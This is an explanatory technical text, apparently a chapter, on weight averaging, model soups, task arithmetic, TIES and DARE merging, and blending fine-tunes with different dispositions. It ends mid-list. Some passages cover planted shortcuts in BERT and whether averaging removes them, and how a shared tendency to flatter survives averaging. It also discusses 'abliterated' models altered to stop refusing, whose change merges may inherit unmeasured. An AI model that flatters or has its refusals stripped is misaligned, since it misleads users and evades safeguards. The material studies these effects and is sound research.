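Two models that compute f(w) = w², with w = 0.9 and w = 1.1, output 0.81 and 1.21, which differ by 0.40. An ensemble averages these outputs and gives 1.01, while a model with the averaged weight gives 1.00, a difference of 0.01. If the two models were half as far apart, at 0.95 and 1.05, the difference between their outputs would halve to 0.20, and the difference between the ensemble and the averaged model would shrink to a quarter of its size, 0.0025.

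Real networks behave roughly this way. Izmailov and colleagues collected a series of networks from one training run and found that consecutive networks gave the same label to at most 87.3 percent of test images. The network made by averaging their weights agreed with their ensemble on 95.3 percent.

Wortsman and colleagues worked out what the remaining difference does to the loss of a two-model soup. Their approximation is

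soup loss − ensemble loss ≈ ½α(1−α)(V − C).

Here C is the second derivative of the soup's loss with respect to α, which is positive where the loss curves upward along the line. V, which is never negative, measures how unevenly the two models' scores differ across the possible answers. It is small if the models are similar or the soup is confident. A soup can therefore beat an ensemble if the loss curves upward enough. The approximation worked well except at the highest learning rate, where the fine-tunes lay far from the base model. Unlike ensembles, soups did not give more accurate levels of confidence than single models.

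### What cancels and what remains

A quadratic loss shows more directly why the average improves on its ingredients. Suppose that near its minimum θ* the loss is

L(θ) = L* + ½(θ − θ*)ᵀH(θ − θ*),

where the matrix H contains the curvatures. Suppose also that fine-tune i ends at θ* + b + εᵢ. The error b is common to all the fine-tunes, while the errors εᵢ are independent of each other and zero on average. Write B = ½bᵀHb for the loss due to the common error and S for the expected value of ½εᵢᵀHεᵢ, the loss due to scatter. The expected loss above the minimum is then

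- B + S for a single fine-tune, and
- B + S/k for the average of k fine-tunes.

With four fine-tunes and invented values for B and S, this gives the following.

| Common part B | Scatter S | One fine-tune | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.085 |

If the models have no error in common, averaging four of them divides the excess loss by four. In the other two rows, the single fine-tunes are equally good, but averaging removes 60 percent of the excess loss in one row and 15 percent in the other. Adding more models would not help much in the last row, because the loss cannot fall below 0.08 however many are averaged.

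Real fine-tunes are never fully independent, since they share a base model and usually their data. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, take this into account. For squared error, they show that the expected error of an average of k models is

bias² + var/k + ((k−1)/k)·cov + terms of order ‖Δ‖².

The bias is the error of the average prediction over many possible training runs. The variance is how much individual models scatter around that prediction, and the covariance is how much two models deviate from it in the same direction. If the variance is 0.08 and the covariance is 0.04, together they contribute 0.05 to the error of a four-model average, compared with 0.02 if the models were independent. If the covariance equals the variance, averaging does not reduce this part of the error.

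Ramé and colleagues therefore recommend averaging models from separate runs with different settings, because these models are more diverse than checkpoints from one run. But more diverse models also tend to be farther apart, which makes the last term larger. Wortsman and colleagues saw the benefit of diversity in pairs of CLIP fine-tunes, where averaging tended to help more when the angle between the task vectors was wider.

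Averaging does not reduce the bias. Ramé and colleagues illustrate this with images of digits whose color correlates with their label in the training set, while the correlation is reversed in the test set. Averaging failed on this test because models that have all learned to rely on color make the same mistake, and so does their average.

The task vectors that Khan and colleagues measured had a length of 6.34 and a cosine of 0.42 between pairs, which suggests how large the shared part can be. They behave as if each consisted of a shared part about 4.1 long and an individual part about 4.8 long, at right angles to each other. Averaging four of them would halve the individual part to 2.4 and leave the shared part unchanged. The shared part includes what the fine-tunes learned about the task and any bad habits they all picked up from the training data.

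### Internal features

The expansion above concerns a network's outputs, but something similar seems to happen inside it. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, compared the features of a blended model, meaning the values that its layers compute for a given input, with a blend of the features of the two original models. They found that at each layer ℓ

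f⁽ˡ⁾(αθᵢ + (1−α)θⱼ) ≈ αf⁽ˡ⁾(θᵢ) + (1−α)f⁽ˡ⁾(θⱼ), with l = ℓ.

The averaged model's features pointed in nearly the same direction as the average of the individual models' features and had nearly the same length, even for fine-tunes on different tasks. The two were also close when several image models fine-tuned on the same task were averaged.

Longer pretraining made the relation more exact, while longer fine-tuning had less effect. Zhou and colleagues also derived a bound on the deviation from linearity. The bound grows with the curvature of the network's output and with the squared distance between the models, and the earlier bound on the loss barrier depends on both in the same way.

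Zhou and colleagues tested image classifiers and the language model T5, and left a thorough study of large language models to later work. Developers have since reported gains from averaging large language models. Those gains are compatible with this explanation, but higher benchmark scores don't show whether the features combine linearly. Zhou and colleagues' theorem extends the result from two models to many by assuming that if models A and B combine linearly, and B and C do too, then so do A and C. They conjectured this from their experiments and did not prove it.

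### Pairs and larger groups

The average of three models can have a higher loss than the models themselves even when there is no barrier between any two of them. For example, suppose that blending the models in proportions a, b and c, which add up to 1, gives a loss 27abc higher than that of the originals. On the line between any two models, the third proportion is zero, so there is no barrier. But at the equal average, each proportion is one third, so the loss is higher by 27 × (1/3)³ = 1.

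The curvature bound from the previous section can rule this out if it holds over the whole region between the models. If the loss curves downward by no more than m in any direction there, its value at the average exceeds the mean loss of the k models by at most m/2 times their mean squared distance from the average. When every pair is a distance D apart, this limit is

mD²(k−1)/(4k).

For two models it is mD²/8, as before. For five it is mD²/5, and it never exceeds mD²/4, so a larger group is not much riskier in itself. The risk is that m is larger in the interior, which tests of pairs don't cover. This may be partly why Kozodoi and colleagues' average of five overtrained models did poorly. A greedy soup avoids the problem because every step tests the average itself.

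### Averaging in released language models

In reports from 2025 and 2026, several developers describe how they used averaging in their released language models. The closest to a model soup is the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the developers averaged separate runs of midtraining, a stage in which a pretrained model trains further on selected text. For the version with 7 billion weights, they averaged three runs on a sample of 50 billion tokens, each in a different order. For the versions with 13 and 32 billion weights, they averaged three runs on 100 billion tokens and one on 300 billion. In earlier tests on six data mixtures, the average of three runs always matched or beat the best single run.

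*GLiDE* (2026) describes a model that assigns a probability to each of several options. The released version is the average of two runs with different random seeds. In earlier training rounds, the developers also averaged the new weights with those from the start of the round, which halves each round's change and helps preserve what the model had already learned. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) averages two checkpoints from one lineage, after checking that corresponding weight matrices matched. It compares the finished model with the Qwen model that training started from, which cannot isolate the effect of averaging.

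Cohere's Command A combines models trained for different domains. *Command A* (2025) reports that Cohere took a weighted average of the models and searched for each model's share by hand. Giving one model a larger share usually improved performance in its domain, but the losses in other domains were harder to predict. More complex methods, including arithmetic on task vectors, brought no significant improvement.

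Other developers average checkpoints from one run. The released A.X K2 base model is a weighted average of the last six pretraining checkpoints, which span roughly 8 billion tokens. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes such averages as consistently stronger than any single checkpoint in that window. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that Nvidia also chose a merged base checkpoint for that model's later training. The base model that several fine-tunes share can therefore be an average itself.

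Averaging of this kind has much the same effect as lowering the learning rate toward the end of training, since both reduce the noise from recent updates. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) found that merging checkpoints trained at a constant learning rate could match a model whose learning rate had been lowered. Merging should add little if a long decay has already removed most of the noise, and Nvidia's developers did find it most effective for shorter decays.

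Averaging does not always help. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) tested 22 merged checkpoints and kept an unmerged one as its main base model. Some of the merged checkpoints were slightly better in German, but with trade-offs.

### Shared and unshared flaws

Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023), in *Fuse to Forget*, tested whether averaging removes flaws that only some models have. They fine-tuned BERT to judge film reviews and planted shortcuts in part of the training data. In one case, the order of two special tokens revealed the correct label. They trained six models until each had reliably learned a different shortcut. The average of the six had almost completely lost all the shortcuts and judged ordinary reviews slightly better than the individual models. A single model trained on the combined data kept most of the shortcuts.

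When two models shared one shortcut and each also had one of its own, averaging their weights kept the shared shortcut, with a small loss of accuracy, and tended to remove the two unshared ones.

Memorized text followed the same pattern, though less sharply. Zaman and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of GPT-2, each on 3,000 news articles, 1,000 of which were common to all three. They scored memorization by comparing the likelihood each model assigned to the articles with the likelihood the original GPT-2 assigned. The original scores 1.00, and models that have memorized more score lower.

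| Model | Articles in one model's set only | Articles in all three sets |
|---|---|---|
| The fine-tune trained on them | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Average of the three fine-tunes | 0.65–0.66 | 0.24 |

The average retained nearly all of the shared memorization and lost much, but not all, of the rest. Averaging can therefore weaken an unshared flaw without removing it. It can also spread the flaw to a model that lacked it. Averaging a classifier biased by the author's age with one biased by the author's gender reduced each model's main bias by more than half, but gave each a little of the other's.

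These were small models with simple flaws, but the mathematics suggests what to expect of dispositions. For example, a model's tendency to flatter can be measured as the share of its answers, over many prompts, that flatter the user. If this share changes smoothly with the weights and the fine-tunes are close together, the expansion used for outputs also applies to it, and the average model's rate will be near the mean of the individual rates. Averaging four fine-tunes that flatter in 34, 38, 42 and 46 percent of their answers would give a model that flatters in about 40 percent. Averaging removes the differences between the four and keeps the tendency they share, whether it came from the base model or from similar training data.

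The greedy recipe protects against a tendency to flatter only if the held-out test penalizes flattery. If flattering answers score as well as honest ones, or better, the procedure won't reject a model for flattering, and every model it keeps may have the same flaw.

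## How task arithmetic combines different fine-tunes

Averaging suits fine-tunes that have all learned the same task. If eight fine-tunes have learned eight different tasks, their average contains each task vector at an eighth of its strength. Task arithmetic instead adds task vectors to the base model, or subtracts them, and scales the total by whatever factor works best. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method and tested it on image and text models.

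### Adding, subtracting and scaling

With θ₀ for the base model's weights, every edited model has the form

θ = θ₀ + λτ,

where τ is a combination of task vectors and λ is a scaling factor that the developer picks on held-out data.

- Addition uses τ = τ₁ + τ₂ + … to make one model that can do several tasks. With k tasks, λ = 1/k gives the plain average of the fine-tunes.
- Negation uses τ = −τ₁ to make the model worse at task 1.
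- Analogy uses τ = τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A) to improve a task that relates to C as B relates to A.

Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight kinds of images, including cars, traffic signs, handwritten digits and satellite pictures. Models made by adding two task vectors kept, on average, 98.9 percent of the separate fine-tunes' accuracy. The best model made by adding all eight kept 91.2 percent.

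"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" reports that subtracting a task vector from the largest CLIP model cut accuracy on the corresponding task from an average of 64.8 percent to 19.0 percent, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 75.5 to 72.9 percent. The paper also tests subtraction on a trait, toxicity, by fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on toxic internet comments, subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model, and running a toxicity classifier on a thousand generated texts.

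| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic texts (%) | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57 | 16.6 |
| Original minus the toxic task vector | 0.8 | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8 | 17.2 |
| Original plus a random vector | 4.8 | 16.4 |

The random vector had the same magnitude as the task vector, so the direction of the change mattered, not just its size. The same method yields task vectors for traits such as sycophancy. Subtraction is risky, though, because the point θ₀ − λτ lies on the far side of the base model from the fine-tune, where the connection between sibling fine-tunes guarantees nothing. Song and Zheng warn that too large a λ damages general abilities along with the target.

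The gains from analogies were smaller. To classify the sentiment of Yelp reviews without labeled Yelp examples, Ilharco and colleagues took a task vector for classifying the sentiment of Amazon reviews, added one for predicting the text of Yelp reviews and subtracted one for predicting the text of Amazon reviews. With the smallest T5 model, this gave 89.9 percent accuracy, compared with 88.6 for the Amazon fine-tune and 91.1 for a model trained on labeled Yelp reviews. With the largest T5 model they tested, accuracy was only 0.1 points higher than the Amazon fine-tune's.

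Scaling can help even with a single task vector. *Task Vector Descent* (Baumann, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) trained language models on one domain after another and, after each domain, kept only a fraction λ of the change in weights. Intermediate fractions often gave better average performance across domains than keeping the full change, especially after long stretches on one domain. The paper attributes this to the full change overshooting. Suppose one domain's loss is (w − 1)², another's is w², and training on the first moves w from 0 to 1. The average loss is 0.5 at both ends and 0.25 halfway.

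They also found that models do not always stay connected to their base model. Blending a small instruction-tuned model with versions of it fine-tuned at length on mathematics worked well, but severe barriers separated Qwen2.5 base models from their Qwen2.5-Coder descendants, whose further training was on the scale of pretraining.

### What a second task vector costs the first task

Suppose that the loss on task 1 is quadratic with curvature matrix H₁, and that fine-tuning reached its minimum at θ₀ + τ₁. Adding τ₂ moves the model away from that minimum by exactly τ₂, so the loss on task 1 rises by

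½τ₂ᵀH₁τ₂.

This rise is called interference. Since H₁ has no negative curvature at a minimum, the rise is zero only if τ₂ lies entirely in directions where the task 1 loss is flat.

The table below illustrates the possibilities using a model with two weights, u and v, which are both zero in the base model. In every row, the base model has a loss of 1 on task 1 and the first fine-tune has a loss of 0.

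| Loss on task 1 | τ₁ | τ₂ | Cosine between them | Loss on task 1 after adding both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (u − 1)² | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (u − 1)² | (1, 0) | (0.5, 1) | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| (u − 1)² | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.71 | 0 |
| (u + v − 1)² | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows show that the angle between task vectors does not determine the interference. The vectors in the third row point in similar directions and do not interfere at all, while those in the last row are at right angles, yet adding τ₂ cancels the whole benefit of τ₁.

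The last row also shows why linear connectivity is not enough for addition to work. The fine-tunes at (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have zero loss on task 1, as does every point on the line between them, so they are linearly connected. But their sum, at (1, 1), is not on that line. The two task vectors make the same improvement in different directions, so adding both applies that improvement twice.

A smaller λ reduces this kind of damage but also weakens each skill. To see the trade-off, let a be the loss that task 1 would recover from its own task vector and c the cost that each of the other k − 1 task vectors imposes on it at full strength. If the task vectors affect task 1 independently, so that the cross terms τᵢᵀH₁τⱼ vanish, its loss above the minimum is

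(1 − λ)²a + λ²(k − 1)c,

which is smallest at λ = a/(a + (k − 1)c). With eight tasks and c a twentieth of a, the best λ is 0.74. If c is a fifth of a, it is 0.42. If every other task vector disturbs task 1 as much as its own vector helps, the best λ is 1/8, the plain average. Averaging is therefore the cautious end of task arithmetic, and stronger addition pays only if interference is small.

The sum θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂) is also the midpoint between two models, θ₀ + 2λτ₁ and θ₀ + 2λτ₂, so the blending of internal features that Zhou and colleagues observed extends to added task vectors. They did not explain why averaging features should produce a model that does both tasks well.

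### Weight disentanglement

A stricter requirement than low loss is that each task vector should change the model's outputs only on its own task. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, call this weight disentanglement. Let D₁, D₂ and so on be the sets of inputs belonging to the tasks, with no overlap between them. The condition is that

f(x; θ₀ + Σ αₜτₜ) = f(x; θ₀ + αᵢτᵢ) if x is in Dᵢ, and f(x; θ₀) if x is in none of them.

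The combined model must produce exactly the same output on a traffic sign as it would with the traffic-sign vector alone, and the same output as the base model on an input unrelated to any of the tasks. The condition concerns independence rather than quality, so a model that is bad at every task can satisfy it.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured departures from weight disentanglement, the property that each task vector affects the model only on its own task's inputs. They counted how often adding a second task vector changed the predicted label on the first task's images, and vice versa. For CLIP, these changes were rare close to the base model and common once both scaling factors exceeded 1, which agrees with the usual finding that the best scaling factor is below 1.

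They also replaced the network with its linear approximation around the base model,

f_lin(x; θ₀ + τ) = f(x; θ₀) + τᵀ∇f(x; θ₀),

and fine-tuned that instead. In such a model, the effects of two task vectors on an output simply add up. An ordinary network has further terms that involve both vectors at once, the largest of which is τ₁ᵀ(∇²f)τ₂, and linearizing removes them. Direct spillover remains possible, because τ₂ still changes the outputs on task 1 unless τ₂ᵀ∇f(x; θ₀) is zero for that task's inputs.

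| CLIP model | Fine-tuning | Accuracy after adding 8 task vectors (%) | Share of single-task accuracy kept (%) | Accuracy on a task after subtracting its vector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (smaller) | Ordinary | 71.4 | 76.5 | 24.0 |
| ViT-B/32 (smaller) | Linearized | 76.5 | 85.4 | 10.9 |
| ViT-L/14 (larger) | Ordinary | 85.1 | 88.8 | 18.0 |
| ViT-L/14 (larger) | Linearized | 88.5 | 93.5 | 7.9 |

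Linearized fine-tuning was better at both addition and subtraction, although its advantage in addition was smallest for the largest model. It takes more computation, by a roughly constant factor.

Task arithmetic with ordinary fine-tunes relies partly on the nonlinear part of the network, so near-linear fine-tuning doesn't fully explain why it works. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this by putting the ordinary task vectors into the linear approximation of the network. For the smaller model, accuracy after adding all eight vectors fell from 71.4 to 57.1 percent.

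A common starting point is not enough either. Separate fine-tunes of the smaller model from the same random weights averaged 48.5 percent, but adding the sum of their task vectors to those weights gave a model that scored only 5.5 percent, about the same as the untrained network. Frankle and colleagues had also found that larger networks that share only their random starting weights are not connected. Pretraining seems to produce both properties, though the two-weight example shows that one can occur without the other.

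Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, propose a reason for this. If a pretrained model uses separate internal features for separate tasks, fine-tuning on one task changes weights that hardly affect the others. They prove that complete separation would give disentanglement if the linear approximation holds, but note that real tasks often share features, which breaks the guarantee. To address this, they add a penalty during fine-tuning that pushes the columns of each weight update toward right angles with one another. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) uses a penalty with a similar purpose in linearized fine-tuning.

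### Nearly orthogonal task vectors

Ilharco and colleagues noticed that task vectors for different tasks were usually close to orthogonal, and speculated that this was why adding them caused little interference. The exceptions were vectors for related tasks, such as those involving two kinds of satellite pictures. Later measurements confirm that task vectors are usually close to orthogonal, but only partly support the explanation.

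In *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026) trained LoRA updates for seven separately pretrained CLIP models of the same design. They used the same eight kinds of images for each model, with three runs for each combination.

| Base model | Task | Mean cosine between updates |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 0.424 |
| Same | Different | 0.014 |
| Different | Same | 0.0002 |

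The first figure almost equals the 0.42 that Khan and colleagues measured between full fine-tunes of a quite different model. The second corresponds to an angle of about 89 degrees, so those updates are nearly orthogonal. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are also nearly orthogonal, with a typical cosine of 1/√N in N dimensions. These updates span about 14 million weights, so chance would give a cosine of around 0.0003. Updates for different tasks on the same base model are therefore much more alike than random directions are.

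This small similarity is enough to identify a fine-tune's base model. Kawamoto and colleagues compared each update with updates for other tasks, picked the base model whose updates had the highest average cosine similarity, and were right every time. The common base thus detectably affects the direction of fine-tuning, though we can't infer anything about behavior from that alone.

The updates also did not improve accuracy on base models other than their own. Adding six updates trained for the same task on other base models left average accuracy at 59.9 percent, the same as with no update. Adding the model's own update to those six raised it to 90.1 percent, compared with 90.3 percent for that update alone. Kawamoto and colleagues note that orthogonality alone does not imply that an added update will leave predictions unchanged, so they measured the effect on accuracy separately. Liu and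 colleagues likewise treat orthogonality as a sign of separate features, not as the cause of disentanglement.

### TIES and DARE

Several methods try to reduce interference by editing the task vectors before combining them. *TIES-Merging* (2023) is aimed at two problems: many small changes that contribute mostly noise, and fine-tunes that push the same weight in opposite directions. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) gives the procedure:

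1. Trim each task vector by setting its smallest changes to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes and elect the sign of the total.
3. Average only the changes that have the elected sign, and leave out the zeros.
4. Multiply the result by λ and add it to the base model.

The next table follows three weights through these steps. The changes from the three fine-tunes are invented, and the trimming step removes any change smaller than 0.2.

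| Changes in the three fine-tunes | Plain average | TIES, before scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.6, −0.1 | 0.43 | 0.7 |
| 0.5, −0.9, 0.02 | −0.13 | −0.9 |
| 0.04, −0.03, 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 |

In the first row, TIES prevents small changes from diluting large ones. In the second, it resolves a conflict by keeping the larger change and discarding the other fine-tune's change. But TIES examines each weight separately, so it can miss interference between changes to different weights. In the last row of the earlier two-weight example, the two task vectors change different weights, so they don't conflict at either weight, and TIES would still arrive at (1, 1), where the loss is 1, unless λ were smaller.

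*Language Models are Super Mario* (2023) introduced DARE ("drop and rescale"), and *Dynamic Base model Shift for Delta Compression* (2025) gives the formula. DARE sets each change in a task vector to zero with probability p and multiplies the remaining changes by 1/(1 − p). If p is 0.9, about one change in ten remains, at ten times its original size, so the expected value of every change stays the same. Each hidden unit adds up thousands of these changes, and the random errors largely cancel. After DARE removed 90 percent of the changes, the internal features of language models still had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the originals. Dropping changes without rescaling usually gave worse results, especially at high p.

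Thinning is meant to reduce collisions. At p = 0.9, the chance that two task vectors both keep their change to a given weight is only 1 percent. The quadratic model suggests that this doesn't reduce the expected interference, however. Averaged over the random choices, the cost to task 1 becomes

½τ₂ᵀH₁τ₂ + ½ · p/(1 − p) · Σ hᵢτ₂ᵢ²,

where hᵢ is the curvature for weight i alone. The added term is never negative. In the second row of the two-weight example, τ₂ shifts u by 0.5 and costs task 1 a loss of 0.25. With p = 0.5, DARE shifts u by either 0 or 1, at an average cost of 0.5.

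In tests, DARE performs about as well as plain addition. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) compared the two on six CLIP and T5 models, and DARE's average accuracy ranged from 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. It is also unclear how much the random dropping matters. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) argues that it is sufficient but not necessary for preserving performance, and that other edits work if their effects on the loss are random enough to cancel. The clearest finding from DARE is that a task vector contains a great deal of redundancy.

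### A test on public fine-tunes

In the experiments that made these methods popular, each fine-tune had its own well-defined task. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, published in Transactions on Machine Learning Research, instead merged fine-tunes that people had publicly released. They downloaded 12 for each of four starting models (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B), covering mathematics, medicine, finance, Italian, home automation and many other subjects. For each starting model they merged 15 random groups of two, four, six, eight and ten fine-tunes, and then all twelve. They scored the merged models on 16 standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

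The next table gives the average change in accuracy from the starting model, in percentage points. The individual fine-tunes averaged 1.1 points below the starting model, and only a quarter of them beat it.

| Method | 2 merged | 6 merged | 12 merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.74 | +1.02 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −2.04 | −2.36 |
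| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.97 | −5.36 |

Model Stock moves from the base model toward the average of the fine-tunes, and moves less when their directions differ more. TSV-Merge and Iso-C both break each weight update into its main directions. TSV-Merge then makes those directions orthogonal, while Iso-C makes them equally strong. Subspace Boosting strengthens the weaker directions. Adding it to task arithmetic made little difference when all twelve models were merged, but lowered the score by 4.5 points when only two were merged. The study did not include DARE.

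Every task-arithmetic merge of six or more models beat its starting model, and no other method in the table was as reliable. Hitit and colleagues also report that merges of four or more usually beat the best individual fine-tune, except for Llama 3.1 8B. That claim is doubtful because, by their own figures, 9 of the 12 individual Qwen3 4B fine-tunes scored higher than the one they treated as the best. The comparison with the starting models does not have this problem.

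The ranking is reversed on CLIP. In *Task Alignment*, de Jorge, de Souza and colleagues (2026) found that with eight tasks and the smaller CLIP model, task arithmetic reached 71.1 percent accuracy, TIES 74.8 percent and TSV 85.8 percent. The separate fine-tunes averaged 92.8 percent, and the base model reached 48.3 percent.

Much of the gap comes from differences between the tests. On the CLIP tasks, the base model is poor and each fine-tune is excellent at one thing, so a merge does well by preserving large, useful changes. The public language models were tested on general benchmarks, where their starting models were already strong and most fine-tuning had slightly hurt performance. There, a method that amplifies or protects large changes also preserves the harm, and staying close to the starting model works well. TSV-Merge and Iso-C moved the weights much farther than the other methods.

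"Task arithmetic" can also mean either adding task vectors or averaging them. The software that Hitit and colleagues used divides the sum of the task vectors by their number, which at λ = 1 gives the plain average of the fine-tunes, the uniform soup described in the previous section. For twelve orthogonal task vectors of equal length, the average lies 0.29 times that length from the base model, while the full sum lies 3.5 times that length from it. When they switched the division off, accuracy dropped quickly as λ grew. The study is therefore good evidence for averaging a miscellaneous collection of fine-tunes and evidence against adding their task vectors at full strength.

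For TIES, Hitit and colleagues kept the largest 10 percent of changes and scaled the merged change by λ = 0.1, because accuracy fell steadily at higher values of λ. At that scale, the merged change could do little good or harm. They suggest that trimming and sign election remove the small and conflicting changes that would otherwise cancel in an average, leaving large ones that serve no common function. They also seem to have chosen these settings on the same benchmarks used for the final scores, which may slightly inflate every method's scores.

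Merging caused fewer problems when the tasks were clearly separate. A smaller experiment merged three mathematics and three medical fine-tunes of Qwen3 models. With task arithmetic or TIES, the merge of all six performed about as well in each field as a merge of that field's three models alone. This suggests that the difficulty comes mainly from overlapping or conflicting training rather than from language models as such.

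Each of the four collections also contained at least one "abliterated" model, a version altered to stop refusing requests. None of the 16 benchmarks measures refusals, so the scores cannot show whether the merges inherited this change.

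## What happens when fine-tunes with different dispositions are mixed

Blending the weights of two fine-tunes of one model can produce a working model even when the two behave in opposite ways. As one fine-tune's share of the blend increases, some dispositions change roughly in proportion, while others flip from one fine-tune's behavior to the other's over a narrow range of shares.

### A thinking model and a non-thinking model

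Alibaba publishes two specialized versions of Qwen3-4B. The Instruct version answers directly. The Thinking version first writes out a long chain of reasoning, marks its end with a special closing token, and then answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*, blended the two,

θ(λ) = λθ(Thinking) + (1−λ)θ(Instruct),

and ran the blends on several benchmarks. AIME 2025 consists of hard competition mathematics problems, and each model answered every problem 64 times. IFEval checks whether a model obeys instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit.

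| λ | AIME answers with the closing token (%) | AIME accuracy (%) | IFEval score (%) | Tokens per IFEval answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Instruct) | 0.0 | 46.6 | 83.5 | 1,174 |
| 0.2 | 0.0 | 52.2 | 79.7 | 4,933 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 55.8 | 70.2 | 6,492 |
| 0.5 | 59.6 | 62.5 | 68.8 | 2,932 |
| 0.6 | 100.0 | 71.0 | 85.9 | 1,445 |
| 0.8 | 99.9 | 80.5 | 86.9 | 1,556 |
| 1 (Thinking) | 99.9 | 80.4 | 86.6 | 2,091 |

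Between λ = 0.4 and λ = 0.6, the share of AIME answers with a marked reasoning passage jumps from 1.4 to 100 percent. Accuracy on the same problems rises through this range, and it never falls more than 4.3 points below a straight line between the two parents' scores. On IFEval, the equal blend scores about 16 points below the corresponding line. The two models are therefore close to linearly connected on AIME but clearly not on IFEval.

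Wu and colleagues point out that some IFEval instructions limit the length of the answer, and blends with a small Thinking share already write at length, which explains the drop in score. In one of their examples, the λ = 0.4 blend reasons for a paragraph about a simple multiple-choice question, produces a tool-calling token instead of the token that should close its reasoning, and then answers. If the scoring software ignores only text before a closing token, it counts all of that reasoning as part of the answer.

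This also means that the sharp switch in the table is in the marker, and that the reasoning itself starts at a lower λ. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the average answer grew from 570 tokens at λ = 0 to 5,634 at λ = 0.4, where only 4 percent of answers contained the closing token.

The two parents, Instruct and Thinking, have very similar weights, even though they differ completely in whether they mark off a reasoning passage. Wu and colleagues compared four Qwen3-4B models in pairs, using a measure σ that is smaller the more alike two sets of weights are. Instruct and Thinking had the lowest value of the six pairs, 0.027, while their values against the pretrained base were 0.056 and 0.064. They probably share most of their fine-tuning and split late. If σ behaves like an ordinary distance, their task vectors have a cosine of about 0.9, whereas Khan and colleagues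 measured 0.42 between repeated fine-tunes on one task.

The same pattern appears in other models at different values of λ. In a larger Qwen3 pair with 30 billion weights, 1.5 percent of AIME answers contained the closing token at λ = 0.55, 48.1 percent at 0.6 and all of them at 0.8. In *Assembly of Experts*, Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues (2025) blended two descendants of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion weights: R1, which reasons at length, and V3-0324, which does not. They began every answer with the token that opens a reasoning passage and counted how often the closing token followed. Blends usually produced it if their R1 share was at least 0.504 and generally did not if it was smaller. General ability tended to rise smoothly with the R1 share, and every blend still worked.

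Some parts of the network contribute more to the habit than others. When Wu and colleagues left the feed-forward layers (which process each token separately) out of the blend at λ = 0.8, the share of marked AIME answers fell from 99.95 to 0.68 percent. Leaving out the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, hardly changed that share but lowered accuracy from 80.5 to 71.5 percent. Klagges and colleagues used a similar division to build a model that combines R1's routed experts (blocks of weights, of which a few are active for each token) with the rest of V3-0324. It reasoned about as well as R1 with 40 percent fewer output tokens.

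### Why some dispositions switch

A sudden change in behavior does not require a sudden change inside the network. A model turns raw scores into probabilities, and probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1. It is therefore more plausible that the raw scores of sibling fine-tunes blend linearly than that their probabilities do. For a behavior with probability p, this suggests

log[p/(1−p)] = a + bλ,

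where the left side is the log-odds of the behavior. The following table applies the formula to two invented pairs of fine-tunes.

| λ | Parents at 20% and 80% | Parents at 0.005% and 99.995% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.005% |
| 0.25 | 33% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 67% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 80% | 99.995% |

The same rule governs both pairs, but the first changes almost in a straight line and the second switches abruptly. They differ because b, the gap between the parents in log-odds, is 2.8 for the first pair and about 20 for the second.

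The Qwen3-4B results are consistent with this. The AIME rates of 1.4 percent at λ = 0.4 and 59.6 percent at λ = 0.5 are log-odds of −4.25 and 0.39. A straight line through these two points gives 5.03, or 99.3 percent, at λ = 0.6, where the measured rate was 100.0 percent. One correct extrapolation is weak evidence, but it shows that a steep, steady trend in the scores would be enough to produce these rates.

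Averaging results over many prompts can hide abrupt changes in behavior. Suppose a blend switches from compliance to refusal at λ = 0.3 on one prompt, at 0.5 on another and at 0.8 on a third. Over hundreds of such prompts, the refusal rate will rise gradually even though each answer switches abruptly. The earlier estimate that an average of several fine-tunes flatters about as often as they do on average is therefore safest when their rates are similar and middling. It can be badly wrong when one fine-tune always shows a trait and the other never does.

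### The direction between two opposite fine-tunes

The difference between two opposite fine-tunes can itself serve as a tool for changing behavior. The method, sometimes called contrastive weight steering, has three steps:

1. Fine-tune one copy of a model on examples of a behavior and another copy on examples of its opposite, which gives θ₊ and θ₋.
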